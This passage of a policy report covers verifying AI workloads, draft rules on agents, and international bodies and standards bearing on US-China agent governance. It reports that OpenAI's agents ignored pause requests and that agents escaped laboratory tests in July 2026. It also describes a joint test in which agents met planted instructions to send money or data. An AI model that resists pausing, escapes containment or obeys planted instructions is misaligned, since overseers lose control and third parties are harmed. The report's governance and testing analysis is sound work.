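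Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the electric current flowing into a chip and used a reference recording to train a program to recognise permitted work. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the short periods in which the chip was secretly training a model, including when the operator tried to disguise it. The main weakness is that the method, like logs a company chooses itself, relies on evidence the operator can influence. If the operator was already training a model during the reference recording, the program could learn to treat training as normal and miss it later without any warning.

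There was also one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if each chip in a 10,000-chip data centre produced alarms that often, inspectors would have to investigate about 27,000 a day.

Even a perfect system for telling whether a chip is training a model or running one would reveal little about agents, because an agent doing research and an agent breaking into a hospital's computers both look like a model running. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) distinguishes checks on training from checks on whether a data centre runs only permitted models. The second kind reveal more about agents, but a permitted model can also misbehave.

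Small gaps also matter more for agents than for training. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log all their computing for auditors, and think that extra precautions could limit the error to about 6%. That may be good enough for slowing AI research, but for a company with a million chips, 6% is 60,000 chips, enough for 7,500 servers like the one described above.

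### Which method suits which rule

For the six draft rules on agents, the best evidence mostly comes from logs, auditors and the people whose systems an agent enters.

| Rule | Best evidence | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable agents | Signed visits in websites' records, matched to company logs | Agents that carry no identifier |
| Approval by a person | Sampled logs; an auditor's check of the harness | Whether the person read the request |
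| Protected systems | The hospital's or power company's own records | Who sent the agent |
| Isolated tests | Auditors' visits and reports from employees | Tests the company never declares |
| No unauthorised copying | Records of traffic leaving data centres, and of who rents servers | Copies of open-weight models on private machines |
| Duty to stop | The victim's records, compared with the time of the warning | An agent that has moved elsewhere |

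Auditors could also use the logs to detect careless approval. If someone approved 200 commands in ten minutes, an auditor can reasonably conclude that the person wasn't reading them.

The presidents' reported understanding on military AI would be much harder to check. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, says some checks on data centres are workable but detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons would probably face severe political obstacles. An army would have to let its rival inspect the software that chooses targets, and it could still install a different version after the inspection.

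### Whether modest rules need checks at all

Some rules may not need foreign inspectors, because each country has its own reasons to keep them. Isolated tests and the Lima statement on nuclear weapons are examples. Demanding proof of compliance could delay a useful rule for years while the two sides argued about access.

A rule that both countries would follow anyway changes nothing, even if their governments sign it and call it a success. A rule that does change behaviour usually requires a country to give something up, and that country will worry that the other is cheating. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) argues that countries may be much more likely to agree on rules they can reliably verify.

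But the reply doesn't account for rules that simply coordinate people. Drivers keep to the same side of the road mainly to avoid crashing, yet the rule changes how everyone drives. A shared format for incident messages or agents' identifiers would work similarly.

Even a rule that needs no foreign inspectors will need domestic ones, because the government benefits from the rule but engineers have to follow it. A company racing to finish a test may skip a precaution that its government badly wants it to take.

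Checks between countries matter most when both want a rule but neither trusts the other to keep it. Even an audit that half of all cheats would pass can change what a government does in that situation. In the earlier game with the payoff of 3, a government does better by showing restraint only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above two thirds. Suppose its estimate is 60%, and the rival then passes an audit that a restrained country would pass 95% of the time and a rushing country 50% of the time. The estimate rises to 74% (0.57 out of 0.77), which is enough to make restraint the better choice.

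Limits on how capable a model may be are a harder case. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* considers a rule requiring both countries to declare their largest training runs in advance. Both might want that warning if they expect development to continue and neither thinks a small, temporary lead would bring a lasting monopoly. If a large enough lead could be decisive, each has a reason to hide its work. This is the game with the payoff of 5, in which an audit would help only if a government caught cheating would lose more than it had gained.

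## Bringing in other countries

An agreement between the United States and China would cover the companies that build nearly all of the most capable AI agents, but it would leave out most of the people who use agents and most of those whom agents could harm. The two governments can make a deal first and invite others later, or bring other governments in from the start.

### Two countries first, or many from the start

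MacCarthy and Schonander would start with talks between only the US and China. They think these talks could gradually grow into what the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, calls a trans-governmental network, in which specialist officials from many countries meet regularly. They want any such forum to stay out of regulation.

Small groups agree faster, especially where every member has a veto. If each government independently has a 98% chance of accepting a text, two governments will both accept it 96% of the time and ten will all accept it 82% of the time. With 130, roughly the membership of the UN convention that deals with autonomous weapons, the chance falls to 7%. The true odds are better because many governments follow an ally rather than decide independently, but one determined government can still block everyone else.

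The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons began with identical drafts that the United States and the Soviet Union submitted to a disarmament conference in Geneva in August 1967. Countries without nuclear weapons won several changes, including a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate about their own disarmament, and the treaty opened for signature in July 1968. France and China, which already had the bomb, didn't join until 1992.

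The case for starting wide is that two governments often can't stop an agent by themselves. If a gang in Manila runs an open-weight model on a server in Frankfurt, a call between Washington and Beijing reaches nobody who can disconnect the machine. Many countries also have no one ready to take such a call. The World Internet Conference report found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, which means seven countries at most. (The assessment used public information, so it may have missed some.)

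Other governments may also reject rules they had no part in writing. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said in Shanghai in July that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

The two powers could get some of both advantages by writing their agreement so that others can copy it. The Soviet Union reused the 1972 rules for encounters at sea in this way, signing a similar agreement with Britain in 1986 and with several other NATO members over the next few years. Each new agreement took a single extra negotiation. A published format for incident messages could spread in the same way, and the Philippines, for example, could adopt it without asking anyone's permission.

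### The organisation founded in Shanghai

China is pursuing a wider agreement mainly through the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more joined soon afterwards, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, an article from SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards. The 37 members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Iran and Vietnam, but no major Western democracy.

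China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The organisation operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026). A Council of members makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can set up working groups and admit any non-member state as an observer.

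WAICO's announced priorities are training and technology for developing countries, matching suppliers of AI with buyers, and supporting the UN. None concerns runaway or hijacked agents, though a working group could take up the subject. SESEC notes that most members have limited technical ability, and asks whether they will simply adopt Chinese standards.

So far China has promised fairly little. Xi announced 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years. Even if they all went to WAICO's other 36 members, each country would get about 28 a year. The larger attraction is China's cheap open-weight models. According to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), Chinese agencies have reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download their models. Banning foreign downloads would remove much of WAICO's appeal,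 which may be one reason the October draft on export controls exempted technology that is already public.

### The United Nations

The UN has two new bodies for AI. The General Assembly created the first, a scientific panel, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals and write a yearly summary of the evidence on non-military AI, without telling governments what to do. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Two members nevertheless work at American universities, and two others are Chinese.

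The other body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first meeting of all UN members on AI governance. People and organisations sent in more than 1,500 submissions. Most of the non-government groups ranked safety first, while governments ranked building their own AI capacity first. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a global fund for skills, data and affordable computing.

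That difference in priorities makes a worldwide agreement on agents harder to reach. Many governments see getting AI as more urgent than regulating it, and they will expect something in return for signing. The US and China could offer training in how to detect and disconnect a runaway agent, which would also make their own agreement work better.

### The testing network and its trial of agents

The group with the most practical experience of agents is a network of government testing bodies. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reported that in December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan,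 Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). China is not a member. Kenya also belongs to WAICO.

In 2025 the network tested AI agents together. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists every member except the United States as a participant. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of private information, and Britain led the work on hacking.

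Singapore's team prepared 156 tasks, and the participants translated them from English into eight other languages, including Mandarin. The agents used simulated tools, so nothing they did could cause real harm. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as obtaining a fake passport. Others were harmless, but the agent came across a planted instruction to send money or data to a stranger. A third group contained a trap, such as a request to post a file of tweets, one of which included a password. People who knew each language marked the results, and two other AI models marked them separately.

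Depending on the language, the larger agent, a closed model, passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, and the smaller, an open-weight model, passed between 14% and 35%. A failure didn't always mean harm, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless job or couldn't work the tools. With only 156 tasks and a single run, chance alone could move a score near 50% by about eight percentage points either way.

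The exercise was meant to improve test methods, and its lessons apply directly to a comparison of American and Chinese agents:

- An incompetent agent can look safe. In Farsi the agents often did only part of a harmful task because they couldn't operate the tools. The Canadian testers expect agents to become less safe in Farsi as their skills improve.
- AI models are unreliable markers. One disagreed with the human markers in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. They were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin they were stricter than people. Automatic marking could therefore make a Chinese-language agent look worse than it is.
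- Faults in the test can hide an agent's abilities. In one set of hacking puzzles, the testers found signs of bugs in the simulated computers in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's.

The network finished its first guide for outside testers in July 2026, and AISI says further guidance will focus particularly on agents. Chinese laboratories can read the published methods but have no say in them.

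Admitting China would require deciding which institution should take the seat. Triolo, writing in Graylin and colleagues, considers the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the country's most capable tester of frontier models. But it also builds its own models, and he found little public evidence that it can demand access to unreleased models from Alibaba or DeepSeek. Some American officials would object to any Chinese member. A smaller step would be for the Shanghai laboratory to repeat one of the network's exercises on the same open-weight model and compare scores, which wouldn't require a membership vote.

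### How each side reads the other's institutions

The United States also leads groups that exclude China. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, an arrangement to secure supplies of minerals, chips and energy for AI. Its members include Japan, South Korea and India. MacCarthy and Schonander also mention a possible US-led coalition to shape AI rules, an idea raised at a G7 meeting in 2026. They would keep both that coalition and WAICO separate from the bilateral talks.

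| Body | United States | China | What it can do | Work on agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | Outside | Founder and host | Train, match buyers with suppliers, set up working groups | None among its announced priorities |
| UN scientific panel | Voted against its members; two Americans serve | Two Chinese members | Summarise evidence | Could cover them in its yearly summary |
| UN Global Dialogue | UN member | UN member | Discuss | No separate programme |
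| Testing network | Member | Outside | Run joint tests, publish guidance | Tests in 2025; guidance planned |
| Pax Silica | Founder | Outside | Coordinate supply chains | None |
| Coalition floated at the G7 | Would lead | Outside | Shape AI rules, if it goes ahead | Not settled |

Each government suspects the other of using its international groups to export its rules. Xiao writes that some in Washington regard WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica. Xi's language about human control adds to their suspicion because, according to Chatham House, human control in practice means control by party bodies such as the internet regulator.

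Chinese writers make the opposite charge. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises a Chinese institute's view that WAICO offers an open, inclusive path, while the American path relies on export controls and exclusive clubs. A columnist quoted by Asia Times (2026) goes further and says Washington is using the bilateral talks to push through global rules that would keep other countries permanently behind. Neither view comes from an official, and the columnist's theory is hard to reconcile with Trump's rejection of global rules.

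Graylin, who attended the Shanghai conference, thinks those suspicious of WAICO are right about China's intentions. But he also thinks that its programme of training and access to computing is close to what the UN wants, and that boycotting it would leave Beijing unopposed. He suggests that outsiders become observers and take part in WAICO's technical work on testing. That seems sensible for a European or Asian democracy, which would learn what WAICO is doing while giving up little. The United States is much less likely to do this under Trump.

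Several people Graylin met in Shanghai also said, without being asked, that they supported an international standard for testing AI safety, modelled on the work of the UN's nuclear agency. Under a more modest proposal from the conference, countries would keep their own laws but agree on how those laws work together, for example by using the same categories of incident and accepting each other's test results. This would suit the United States and China better than a common rulebook, since they regulate agents differently.

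### What experts agreed in Singapore

American and Chinese experts have already agreed on a good deal about agents at a meeting in Singapore, which hosted its second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety in May 2026. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the results in July as the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities, with a companion report on managing the risks of agents. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed.

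The American companies represented included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. Chinese participants included Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, along with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua University and CAICT, the research institute under the industry ministry. Government testing bodies from Britain, Japan and South Korea also took part, but no US government office appears in the list of contributors.

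The companion report draws on what leading developers said about their own safety practices, and also on research and on the rules of several countries, including the United States and China. It sets out ten principles:

- **Design:** give an agent only the access it needs, make its identity traceable, and keep records that others can audit.
- **Testing and release:** check the agent before release, make it resist attacks, and make sure that groups of agents remain stable.
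- **Operation:** monitor the agent as it runs, make it possible to interrupt, keep its behaviour understandable, and have people oversee it.

Developers' practices are more mature for some principles than for others. In some areas, developers already have tools that work together, which makes a common standard easier to reach. Groups of interacting agents are still a research problem, as is the safety of the parts and services developers use to build an agent.

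Several of the six draft rules of conduct closely resemble these principles. Traceable identity and human oversight correspond to the first two rules, and the duty to stop a runaway agent depends on someone being able to interrupt it. No principle corresponds to the draft rules on protected systems and unauthorised copying, which are also subjects on which governments have more at stake.

Nobody at the meeting promised to follow the principles, and the Consensus stresses that it is a scientific document rather than a policy. It also says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so better research won't be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use it. The document is mainly useful to the official talks as a source of wording. A negotiator who proposes a rule on traceable agents can point out that engineers from both Huawei and OpenAI contributed to a text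 that recommends it.

### Standards for how agents communicate

Companies in the two countries may have to cooperate on technical standards even if their governments do not. If a retailer in Chicago wants its buying agent to place an order with the sales agent of a factory in Shenzhen, the two agents need a common message format.

Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, the best-known format for connecting agents to tools, in November 2024. When a harness connects to a service such as a hotel's booking system, the service sends a list of the functions it offers and the information each one needs. The model chooses a function, the harness sends the request in the standard form, and the service returns the result. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent began supporting the protocol in 2025. That December, Anthropic handed it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body it set up with OpenAI and the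 payments company Block under the non-profit Linux Foundation.

Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google gave to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, lets AI agents exchange messages. An agent's owner publishes a short file, called an agent card, that describes what the agent does and how to reach it. Other agents can then send it a task, check its progress or cancel the task.

Older standards bodies are working on agents too. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets the standards that most internet traffic uses, is open to any engineer. People from Huawei and from American companies have submitted early drafts to it on how agents should communicate. Chinese developers are active in the World Wide Web Consortium's community group on agent protocols. Both countries' national standards bodies vote in the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, the main international organisations for industrial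 standards.

Engineers could build parts of two draft rules into these formats. A signed agent card could carry the identifier, and a standard message could signal an agent to stop. The harness would have to act on that message without relying on the model, because in July OpenAI's agents ignored requests to pause. But a flaw in a common format would expose both American and Chinese agents.

Standards can also cause trade disputes. In 2003 China announced that all wireless network equipment sold there would have to use WAPI, its own security standard. Foreign makers would have had to work with Chinese companies that held the technical details. China suspended the requirement in 2004 after American protests, and two years later ISO's members rejected WAPI in favour of a rival standard. A similar dispute could follow if Beijing or Washington required a national format for agents' identifiers.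 American companies can at least attend standards meetings, because the export permission of 2020 and 2022 lets them share certain technology there with blacklisted Chinese companies.

### Thirteen years on autonomous weapons

The UN talks on autonomous weapons show how slow negotiations among many countries can be. In November 2013 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as blinding lasers, decided to discuss weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. They first met to do so in 2014, created a formal group of experts that began work in 2017, and adopted 11 non-binding principles in 2019. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

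On 21 November 2026, countries at the U.N. agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons. The experts have two years to produce a text, and governments haven't decided whether it will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). If talks on AI agents began in January 2027 and moved at the same pace, they would reach the drafting stage in 2040. Trump and Xi reached their reported understanding on human involvement in military decisions in one meeting, though neither government has published the wording.

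The comparison is somewhat unfair to the wide route. Armies want autonomous weapons because they may win battles with them, but no government wants a runaway agent. Wide talks can also move quickly if they leave out the countries that object. In October 1996 Canada invited governments to negotiate a ban on anti-personnel landmines outside the same convention, and 122 of them signed the treaty 14 months later. The United States, Russia and China have never joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared Russia, which had never given up its mines.

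### What other countries can do if the two powers don't agree

Other countries could start with the duty to stop a runaway agent, since local authorities can act against an agent running on a server in Singapore or the Netherlands. A group of countries with many data centres could agree to disconnect servers running such agents within a few hours of a well-supported request from any member. Malaysia would be a useful participant because it belongs to WAICO and has many data centres.

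Other countries could also pass on warnings. National computer emergency teams already exchange technical information through an association called FIRST, which includes teams from both the United States and China. If Beijing did not want to tell Washington about a break-in at a hospital, it might tell Singapore, which could ask the American company involved. But the rivalry can affect such bodies too. FIRST suspended Huawei in 2019 because of American export rules.

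Neutral testing would help because each power's tests favour its own models. A Singaporean or Kenyan team could run the same hijacking test on American and Chinese agents, and Beijing would find the team's scores harder to dismiss than CAISI's. The team could download most of the Chinese models and pay for access to most of the American ones. But it would need permission to test the strongest closed models, and ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026) notes that even the European Union's cybersecurity agency wasn't among the first invited to use Mythos.

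Large markets can set conditions on the sale of AI agents. The EU's AI Act already requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models on its market to report serious incidents, wherever they are based. A company preparing such a report for the EU could also send it to the US or Chinese government with little extra work. Smaller countries could require an identifier and a working stop function in any agent their governments buy. Xiao suggests that third countries play a more modest role by hosting meetings where American and Chinese researchers can speak frankly without jeopardizing future visas.

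Other countries have the least influence over tests inside American and Chinese laboratories, where the escapes of July 2026 began. They can't inspect a test environment in San Francisco or Hangzhou, and by the time an agent reaches one of their servers, it has already escaped. Britain is a partial exception, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.
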